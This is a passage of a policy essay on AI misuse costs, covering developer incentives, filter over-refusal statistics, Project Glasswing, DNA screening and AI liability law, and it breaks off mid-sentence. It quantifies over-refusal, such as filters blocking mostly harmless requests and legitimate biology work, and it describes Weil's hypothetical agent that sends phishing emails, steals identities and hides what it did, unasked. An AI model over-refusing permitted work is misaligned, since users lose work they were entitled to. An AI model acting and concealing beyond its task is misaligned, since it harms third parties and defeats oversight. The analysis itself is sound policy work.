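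Reputation with business customers is probably the strongest of these motives. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company courts them by emphasising safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8bn. At that rate, if a scandal drove away 1% of its business for a year, Anthropic would lose about $670m, nearly three times the cost of the more expensive filter in the earlier example. Large customers also have security staff who can ask awkward questions before they sign, which Akerlof's used-car buyers could not do.

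Regulation is a second reason to spend on preventing misuse, and it has had some influence on Anthropic's policies. The company published its voluntary safety policy in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans. The law can't have caused the original policy, though the hope of heading off stricter rules might have. In December 2025 Anthropic added a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and similar requirements. That framework covers cyberattacks, whereas the voluntary policy's formal thresholds for catastrophic risk do not. Anthropic restricted hacking requests anyway, so the law may have changed the company's documentation more than its practice. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

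Employees' convictions are harder to observe, because a company that believes in safety and one that uses it as a brand will often do the same things. Some facts favour real conviction. Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and weapons even though it risked losing the federal government as a customer. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. But only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that duty, not the people affected. And in September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Staff who feel strongly can hurt a company by embarrassing it or leaving, but they don't set its budget.

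Expected lawsuits give AI developers another reason to spend on preventing misuse, especially developers with a lot of money, because few people bother to sue a company that can't pay. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131bn on hand, enough to pay almost any ordinary claim.

Together, these motives make a reasonable case that developers already have enough reason to act. In the earlier worked example, making a developer bear a quarter of the loss achieved most of the possible saving, so a developer does not have to bear the full loss. A scandal could easily cost a company with demanding customers more than a quarter of the harm done by a single fraud or break-in.

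### Why these motives may not be enough

The same reasoning ought to apply to xAI. Its parent company, SpaceX, also issued a prospectus, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes a warning in such a filing that exploitative images from Grok could damage the company's reputation or drive away users and advertisers. So a company can recognise this risk and still leave its safeguards weak. The difference may lie in its customers, because a bank choosing a model for its staff has more reason to avoid a supplier with a scandal than someone who wants to make pictures does.

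Even cautious business customers protect mainly themselves. They care whether a model leaks their data or embarrasses them. A fake nude of a stranger doesn't leak their data, and it embarrasses them only if it reaches the news. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a related criticism of the prospectus, which counts harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. This is what the law requires of a prospectus, so the omission isn't evidence of indifference, but it does show why self-interest is a limited safeguard against harm to others.

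Delay also weakens the incentive to prevent misuse. A manager who weakens a filter can show higher sales this year and may have left before any resulting attack. Even the certainty of being blamed would not give a developer enough incentive to prevent a catastrophe because, as Anthropic told investors, the loss might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

A company can also damage its reputation by finding and reporting misuse. When Anthropic revealed in 2025 that attackers had used Claude in a large hacking campaign, the Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* pointed out that a developer which reports misuse risks its valuation and attracts regulators, while competitors that stay silent avoid both. A company that looks harder for misuse will also find more of it, so its record may look worse than that of a company that doesn't look. The Next Web noted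 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August disclosures about its safeguards, so readers could mistake Anthropic's unusual openness for carelessness.

Blame also spreads across the industry. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. This gives careful developers a reason to want better safeguards at other companies, and may help explain why some support regulation. The threat does less to restrain a careless developer, because it keeps all the money it saves on safeguards while its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation.

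Competition makes restraint expensive even for a well-meaning company. Mills reports that Anthropic ties its success largely to having the best models, and admits that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing as a sign that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety. I would not put much weight on the filing's tone, because a company addressing investors has reason to sound thrifty.

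Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological weapons is stronger evidence. The threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" certain attackers, and it now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its current models may provide significant help but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thought the new wording described a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario. The change may well have been right on the merits, but Anthropic decided when stricter safeguards were due even though it would have had to pay for them, and potential victims had no say in the decision.

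### The cost of refusing too much

This doesn't mean a developer should refuse every request it is unsure about. Safeguards also affect people who mean no harm, and dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless.

The first version of Anthropic's filters led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The 2026 design reduced this to about 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Suppose people send 100 million harmless requests and 1,000 dangerous ones, and the newer filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones. It would block 950 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

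The average error rate also doesn't show which users are affected. A novelist or an accountant may never trigger the biological filter. If one harmless request in 1,000 concerns advanced biology, and all the mistaken refusals fall on those requests, an average error rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses half of them. Most users would never notice, but the model could be nearly useless to a virologist.

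If a developer's restrictions drive away legitimate users, it loses only their fees, but other people may lose the vaccine or security fix those users were working on. Those people will never know what they missed, whereas a successful attack could make the front page. A developer can therefore be too strict for much the same reason it can be too lax, because most of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. It may make both mistakes at once, by refusing biologists' questions while leaving banks to deal with voice fraud.

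It can be hard to judge which requests to block. Anthropic blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The project would have studied changes that help the virus spread and escape the immune system. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but also to a more dangerous virus. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making value judgments for all of society without democratic oversight.

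Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to abilities that the company restricts for everyone else. This lets Anthropic keep a strict filter without turning away every defender. The program works best for people who can show an employer and credentials, and less well for students or independent researchers.

People whose accounts are banned can appeal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, just over 10% of the appeals. The number of mistaken bans was probably higher than 42,000, because some people who did nothing wrong will have moved to another model instead of appealing. But it was probably far lower than 1.2 million, which is what the same rate would give across all 11.4 million bans, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and many banned accounts may be mass-produced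 fakes.

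## Can the people at risk protect themselves?

A developer's filter blocks harmless requests partly because an honest user and a criminal can ask for the same thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that better models will not solve this problem. They wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output.

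Their main example was phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The danger is in the attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. But the employer's email scanner receives the attachment and can also check links against a list of malicious websites.

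Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same difficulty with bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

The case for defence by those at risk fits Anderson's argument well. A company that runs its own network loses money when an attacker gets in, and it chooses the scanner, the login rules and the staff who watch for intruders. A bank is in a similar position if it has to refund customers who are defrauded. An email scanner works just as well when the email came from an open-weight model that nobody can monitor.

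The argument is weaker where a developer can learn more about its users. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the developer of a closed model can review an account's whole history, which reveals much more than a single request. The developer can also ask users who they are. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary users had every task blocked at the first request, users cleared for defensive work had 46 blocked, and users cleared to carry out authorised attacks had none. Vetting supplied the context that the requests lacked. But Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted the result for ordinary users, since a model that can't tell attackers from defenders has to refuse both.

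### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic tried to directly help the people at risk protect themselves through Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April with eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

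Anthropic paid for most of the early use. It promised up to $100m in credits for running the model and gave $4m in cash to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Participants also needed engineers to check the results and make repairs.

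In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.

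Choosing partners this way makes sense, because a repair by a major software maker can protect all its customers. But it left most organisations waiting for somebody else to act. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

The model was good at finding flaws. It found one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. By October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

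### How many flaws were repaired?

The best public figures on repairs cover a separate part of the work, in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, shown below as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
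| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

So maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May the share had been 14%, or 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported by then. In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that many reports were recent and that it had probably not counted some repairs. It also acknowledged a real shortage of people to do the work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

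VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public list of flaws, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Many details on the list stay hidden until a disclosure period ends, which may explain why it shows fewer repairs than the running count. VulnCheck compared the 217 repairs with all 37,966 possible flaws, including many that nobody could have repaired because Anthropic had not yet reported them. The 12% figure is a fairer measure, but it is still a poor result after seven months.

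VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence against the more alarming claims about the model. It doesn't show that the other flaws were harmless, because attackers may not have known about them. The project's purpose was to repair flaws before attackers found them.

The maintainers had to do much of the checking. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to them without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg examined were not security flaws and six were minor. One project isn't enough to estimate an error rate for the whole programme, but it shows how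 a search that takes little effort can create a lot of work for someone else.

A volunteer maintainer controls the repair but bears almost none of the loss if attackers exploit the flaw in a bank or a hospital. Companies that repair their own code have a stronger reason to hurry, and they usually have paid staff to do the work. Business customers used a public Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the customers fixing their own software.

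Anthropic set up a $35m fund in August to help open-source projects repair flaws and automate the work, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund pays in credits, which can buy a proposed repair, but a volunteer still has to find time to decide whether the repair is safe to use.

### Waiting for the update

A software update protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it. Large organisations often need time to test an update, since a bad one could shut down the system it was meant to protect. A small hospital may have nobody available to test updates, or may depend on a medical scanner whose manufacturer no longer supplies them.

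The credit-rating company Moody's reported that half of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting were still open 87 days after disclosure. The median for other flaws was 107 days. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, notes that the data came from February, so the delays may have changed. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. Zorz's figures make firms look slower than they are, because flaws fixed within a week soon drop out of the count while neglected ones stay in it for years.

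Attackers are much faster. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Surnow (2026) puts the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack at 1.5 days in 2026, down from 2.3 years in 2018. Attackers never use most flaws, so a firm that takes 87 days to install an update may not be attacked, but it is vulnerable for most of that time.

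Finding a flaw can even make an organisation less safe if it is slow to install updates. Perhaps nobody knew about the flaw before. Once the software maker publishes a repair, attackers can work backwards from it to an attack, as the Firefox experiments showed, and use it on computers that haven't been updated.

An organisation that can't keep up with updates still has some options. Anthropic recommended requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed records of network activity. These measures help even if an update doesn't arrive in time. A small firm can also rent software from a company that installs updates for all its customers, which gives control of the updates to someone better able to manage them.

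### Which firms will bear the losses?

Surnow expects the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks to fall on small and foreign firms. Rich firms can afford the best protection, although criminals who demand a ransom have usually preferred to attack them. The casino company Caesars paid $15m in 2023, and few small firms could pay even a hundredth of that.

AI makes attacks cheaper, so small firms that were not worth attacking can become targets. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time and has a one in ten chance of extracting $50,000 from a small firm. The expected return is only $5,000, so the hacker leaves the firm alone. If a model reduces his cost to $1,000, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its wealth and defences have not changed. Moody's warned that small and medium-sized companies could become more attractive targets for this reason.

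Protection is harder for foreign firms because their access to American models depends on the US government. Surnow reports that the White House tried to keep Mythos from foreign firms, and that controls on two later Anthropic models came so abruptly that the company had to cut off access broadly. She thinks wealthy targets abroad may therefore suffer more attacks, while small firms suffer most within the United States.

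Her forecast is plausible, but she supports it with examples of expensive attacks, without data showing how AI has changed the division of losses between large and small firms. Access also widened after the early months of Glasswing that she describes. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Surnow had proposed a similar scanning service to protect small and foreign firms without giving them the model. Such a service would help a small software company more than a dentist's office, which buys its software and has no code to scan.

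Public bodies often have a similar problem. A hospital that must choose between hiring nurses and network engineers may know what it stands to lose and still be unable to prevent the loss. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, observes that many critical systems lack money and skilled staff, and wants governments to identify the most important ones, pay for improvements and coordinate the work.

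Some firms will gain. Surnow points out that security companies' shares rose after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and that demand for Claude boomed. Anthropic therefore sells protection against a danger that models like its own increase. This gives it a reason to help defenders, but a weaker one to make their protection cheap.

### People with no system to defend

Unlike a company, which can monitor its network, a person who hears a familiar voice on the phone has only their own judgment. Rescorla describes a 2025 case in which a mother paid $15,000 after a deepfake of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble. The mother could have hung up and called her daughter's usual number. This precaution is simple but hard to follow in a panic, and it would require people to treat many genuine calls with suspicion. The victims in the earlier worked example had a similarly crude defense.

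Phone companies can already verify the calling number on many calls, and Rescorla suggests extending this to more calls and making unverified ones easier to recognise. But phone companies do not usually bear the loss when a customer sends money to a criminal.

A person can do almost nothing to prevent others from making fake sexual images of her. Removing every photo of herself from the Internet would do some harm to her work and social life, and a classmate could still take a new one. Once a fake is circulating, she can ask websites to delete it, but by then much of the harm has been done, and some copies may remain.

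Narayanan and Kapoor at first treated nonconsensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves. A model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, so it must refuse to make any intimate images to reliably avoid making nonconsensual ones. They thought this refusal was worthwhile. Refusing to draw nudes inconveniences far fewer people than refusing to write emails, so it makes sense to put this safeguard in the model, at least when the developer keeps the model closed.

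For the rest, Rescorla would focus on the large AI services and social networks, which already enforce rules about what people may make or share. This would probably reduce casual abuse without stopping determined users. The deepfake website Mr. Deepfakes closed after press coverage and a new US law, but Rescorla cites research suggesting that its users moved elsewhere and total activity did not fall.

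### Checking orders for DNA

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach seems better suited to biological weapons. A would-be attacker needs materials and equipment as well as instructions. Unlike an AI model, a company that sells synthetic DNA knows which genetic sequence the customer has ordered and where to send the DNA. It can compare the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine researcher.

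But if a DNA company unknowingly supplied part of a weapon, the public would bear nearly all of the harm. Screening costs money and can delay legitimate orders, so a company that screens may lose customers to one that doesn't. Relying on DNA companies therefore moves the problem Anderson described from AI developers to another industry without solving it.

Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who have to verify their customers and screen orders. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which draws on a report in *Science*.

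The government gave DNA companies a commercial reason to screen, since a company that refuses may lose its federally funded customers, but it did not make them pay for an attack. Before the announcement, Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad if foreign companies want to keep selling to the United States. She also found that the industry supported legal requirements, which makes more sense if careful companies currently lose business to careless ones.

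The policy still has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap. Suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warned that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them together. The rules also leave out desktop machines already in use. The federal agency responsible for making the policy work lacks the money to do it.

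If only some suppliers screen, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, an attacker choosing a supplier at random would have a one in five chance of finding one that didn't. An attacker who knew which suppliers screened could avoid them every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

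Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can also make dangerous organisms by altering existing DNA, which screening DNA orders would miss. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would help in any epidemic, including a natural one, but only governments and large institutions can provide them on the necessary scale.

### Exposure without control

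The victims who both stand to lose from an attack and can act to prevent it are mostly organisations that own the targeted system and can afford to defend it. They include large technology companies, software makers that repair their own products, and banks that must refund customers for fraud. Even these organisations may protect only against their own losses. For example, a company that holds customers' personal records can improve its security, but its customers can't, and they will bear some of the harm if the records are stolen.

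Small firms, hospitals and local governments are at risk but can partly protect themselves. They can require safer logins and install updates, but they depend on suppliers to fix flaws and often lack the money or staff to install the fixes quickly. Giving them better tools or paying for skilled help could therefore prevent a good deal of harm without changing who bears the loss. People targeted with a cloned voice can do even less to protect themselves.

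A woman shown in a fabricated image bears the harm but can do almost nothing to prevent it, and the same is true of someone who catches a disease that an attacker released. Making these people bear more of the harm can't make them more careful, because they already bear most of it. AI developers, online platforms, DNA suppliers and governments control the safeguards that would help them.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that defences outside the model impose large costs on everyone else. They wrote that developers should, morally, bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool that could make developers do so.

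## Can liability law make developers bear the cost of misuse?

To make developers pay for misuse, the law has to let victims who never dealt with them seek compensation. Under tort law, an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully harmed her, even if they had no contract. Tort law already applies to AI developers, so this doesn't require a new payment scheme like the one Britain set up for its banks.

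In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Anderson and Moore relied on the same idea. The man who asks for a fake nude can prevent it most easily, since he can choose not to ask. But the threat of damages does little to deter him if nobody can find him or he owns nothing. After him, the developer of a hosted model can often prevent it most easily.

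A court can make a developer pay under either of two rules. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that both rules can lead to the same amount of care. In the earlier worked example, the best spending on safeguards was $9m, which left $10m of expected harm. A strictly liable developer spends the $9m because it bears the whole loss. Under negligence, the developer also spends $9m if the court treats that as reasonable care, because it then owes nothing, whereas spending less would bring its total cost above $19m. The victims then bear the remaining $10m, which the developer would bear under strict liability.

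Shavell also showed that the two rules differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth it. A strictly liable driver would have to decide that himself. The equivalent question for a developer is whether to release a dangerous ability at all, and to how many people.

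### The criminal in between

American courts have long been reluctant to hold sellers liable for their customers' crimes. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Almost anything useful can help somebody do harm, and sellers cannot investigate every customer.

A court can still hold a company liable for someone else's crime, though, if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. In 2008 Florida's supreme court held that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer that lets anyone use a model able to help make a biological weapon looks more like the anthrax laboratory than the car dealer. A company that sells voice cloning is somewhere in between. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for foreseeable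 misuse, but he does not try to settle how far their liability should go.

Liability also depends on the type of harm. American negligence law imposes a general duty to avoid physical injury, but only a narrow duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan discusses this gap mainly for models that malfunction, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. But it would also affect two of the best-documented kinds of misuse, since voice fraud costs the victim money and a fake nude causes distress. Negligence law may therefore make developers liable for a rare biological attack more readily than for the misuse that happens every day.

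Even a victim with a valid type of claim has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. Suppose an attacker used a hosted model to break into a hospital while the developer's filter was off. The hospital would have to show that a working filter would probably have stopped him. The developer could reply that the attacker would have reworded his request or switched to an open-weight model a few months behind the hosted one. The more good alternatives criminals have, the easier it is for each developer to argue that its safeguards would have made no difference.

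Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation. In 1998 Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In 1980 California's supreme court let people harmed by the drug DES recover from its manufacturers according to market share when they could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills.

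People defrauded with a cloned voice have a similar problem, but the DES solution would suit them badly. The drug was the same whoever made it, whereas voice-cloning services have very different safeguards. Dividing damages by market share would charge a company that requires a recorded statement of consent at the same rate as one that asks users to tick a box.

Proof is hardest to find for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model keeps records that may show what the attacker asked for, and these can help a victim sue, but a developer that publishes its weights has no such records. As Ramakrishnan points out, this gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their weights, which is the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court may find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

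### The first cases

The first major ruling came in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. A federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product, which allowed product liability claims as well as negligence claims. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that the company and Google had agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so the ruling remains only a trial court's early decision.

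The parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. In these cases the victim was the user, whom the model allegedly encouraged. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the victim was a third party. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. This still differs from a criminal using the model as a tool, because the claim is that the model led him towards the crime.

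Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok made of her. Her case is closer to misuse because other people asked for the images, and xAI could have made Grok refuse. The suicide cases give little guidance on a claim like hers.

Ramakrishnan wants to make cases like the Raines' easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, he would let a jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. This would help less with misuse, because a model that writes working malware on request has done what its user asked. A victim could call that a malfunction only if people were entitled to expect a refusal.

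### The argument for strict liability

In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too weak a standard for AI developers. When a driver in a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI in the same way. They would check whether the developer used established safety practices, but not whether anyone should have built such a system given how little people know about making it safe.

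Strict liability would make the developer ask that question itself. Weil adds that strict liability works even when experts disagree about the danger. A regulator has to decide in advance how much safety to require, whereas a developer liable for harm can make its own estimate and loses money if that estimate is too low. He thinks the argument is strongest for third parties, because they aren't customers who could switch to another developer.

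Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can apply to the decision to release a product. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right that courts can examine that decision, though Weil may still be right that they usually don't. The disagreement matters less for misuse than for models that go wrong in ways nobody understands, because the AI Security Institute's tests found large differences between developers' safeguards, so a victim's lawyer can often point to a better one that a rival already uses.

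Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further than Weil in one respect. It proposes treating advanced AI like other activities that are dangerous even when done carefully, and making the user and the company hosting the model "jointly and severally" liable. The victim could then collect the whole sum from either. The host would normally pay, since the criminal usually can't. But a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer is both user and host, so his victim would have nobody else to sue under this proposal.

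Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, does not cover deliberate misuse. It would make a developer liable when its AI does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The victim would have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable Internet business. Without being asked, the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities, and hides what it has done. Under the bill, the developer would be liable. If the user had asked for the phishing emails, the bill would not apply, and the victim would have to rely on existing law.

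This is a sensible limit for a bill meant to ensure that somebody is liable, because a user who intends a crime is already liable for it. But that liability does little to help a victim who can't find the user.

### Should a toolmaker answer for a criminal?

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. He also imagines a model that makes it much easier to send emails, which a criminal uses to spread malware. He doubts that any court would hold either developer liable merely for releasing a useful model, but a general rule of strict liability would make both liable.

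His main objection is that strict liability can discourage developers from providing answers that mostly benefit other people. Suppose answering a certain kind of programming question earns the developer $1, brings other people $20 of benefit and causes $5 of expected harm through misuse. Answering leaves society $16 better off, but a strictly liable developer would refuse, because it would gain $1 and pay $5. Under a negligence rule, a court could find that answering was reasonable, and the developer would answer.

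Weil and Shavell would solve this with subsidies for useful AI. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's choice about whether to answer a particular question. The developer in this example would still lose $4 by answering, even if the government gave it a billion dollars a year. The subsidy would have to depend on which questions the model answered, and few governments could run such a scheme well.

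Liability for misuse may also be hard to insure. An AI model can do so many things that its developer cannot list all the ways people might misuse it, and an insurer cannot easily price a risk that nobody can describe. For similar reasons, courts have refused to hold the makers of sound components liable when another company builds them into a dangerous product.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work either. He asks whether the rule should cover the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, or only the ability to carry out a whole attack. The answer depends on each ability's likely harm and benefits, which a court would already weigh in a negligence case. The leading modern summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use from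 this kind of strict liability, so the rule could stop covering dangerous abilities as they spread.

These arguments are strong for programming and biology, where an answer that could help an attacker can also help a defender or a vaccine researcher. They are much weaker for a service that clones a stranger's voice without checking consent, or makes a nude image from a stranger's photo. Such services bring little benefit to anyone but the user and are easier to define, so a legislature could make them strictly liable without doing the same to programming tutors.

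Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, opposes governing AI systems as a whole and prefers clear rules about specific kinds of misuse. He suggests that companies might have to check the identity of people who want access to the most sensitive abilities, much as banks check their customers. This would place the duty on the companies that control access, but it would not compensate anyone. Stout does not claim that it is obviously the right approach.

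### The law in December 2026

The 2024 revision of the European Union's Product Liability Directive will make software companies easier to sue. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their harm.

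Deliberate misuse can fall within the directive, because the maker remains fully liable when a defect and another person's act together cause the harm. A victim would still have to persuade a court that a weak safeguard is a defect. The directive covers only some losses, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could help some people shown in fake nudes. The directive does not cover savings lost to a voice-cloning scam, and a hacked company cannot claim because only individuals can.

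Open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a model for free should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, and courts will probably have to decide.

American law is less settled. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that software companies have largely stayed outside product liability and limit their responsibility through contracts that customers can't negotiate. The *Garcia* ruling is a sign that this may change. But product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that a criminal steals, and Ramakrishnan thinks it would miss many open-source releases. Ordinary negligence law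 can cover both cases.

Several states have passed laws on AI, but these do little for victims of misuse. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, but a developer sued over misuse would blame the criminal instead. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, but it mainly protects the chatbots' users. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act deal with catastrophic misuse, but neither sets up compensation for victims. If a developer broke a promise in its published safety plan, a victim's lawyer might still use that as evidence of carelessness.

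The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). As described, it has the same limit as Weil's bill, since it would cover an agent that steals on its own initiative but not one that steals because its user told it to. For open-weight developers, liability would depend largely on whether the final text counted a copy altered by someone else as the developer's model.

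### A loss larger than the company

A law that covered every kind of misuse could still take no more from a developer than the developer has. A party is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. Ball is a technology enthusiast, but in his essay *2023* he expects misuse of AI to do serious and perhaps catastrophic harm. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes his example of a criminal who uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that causes $5tn of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800bn, so the most it could lose was

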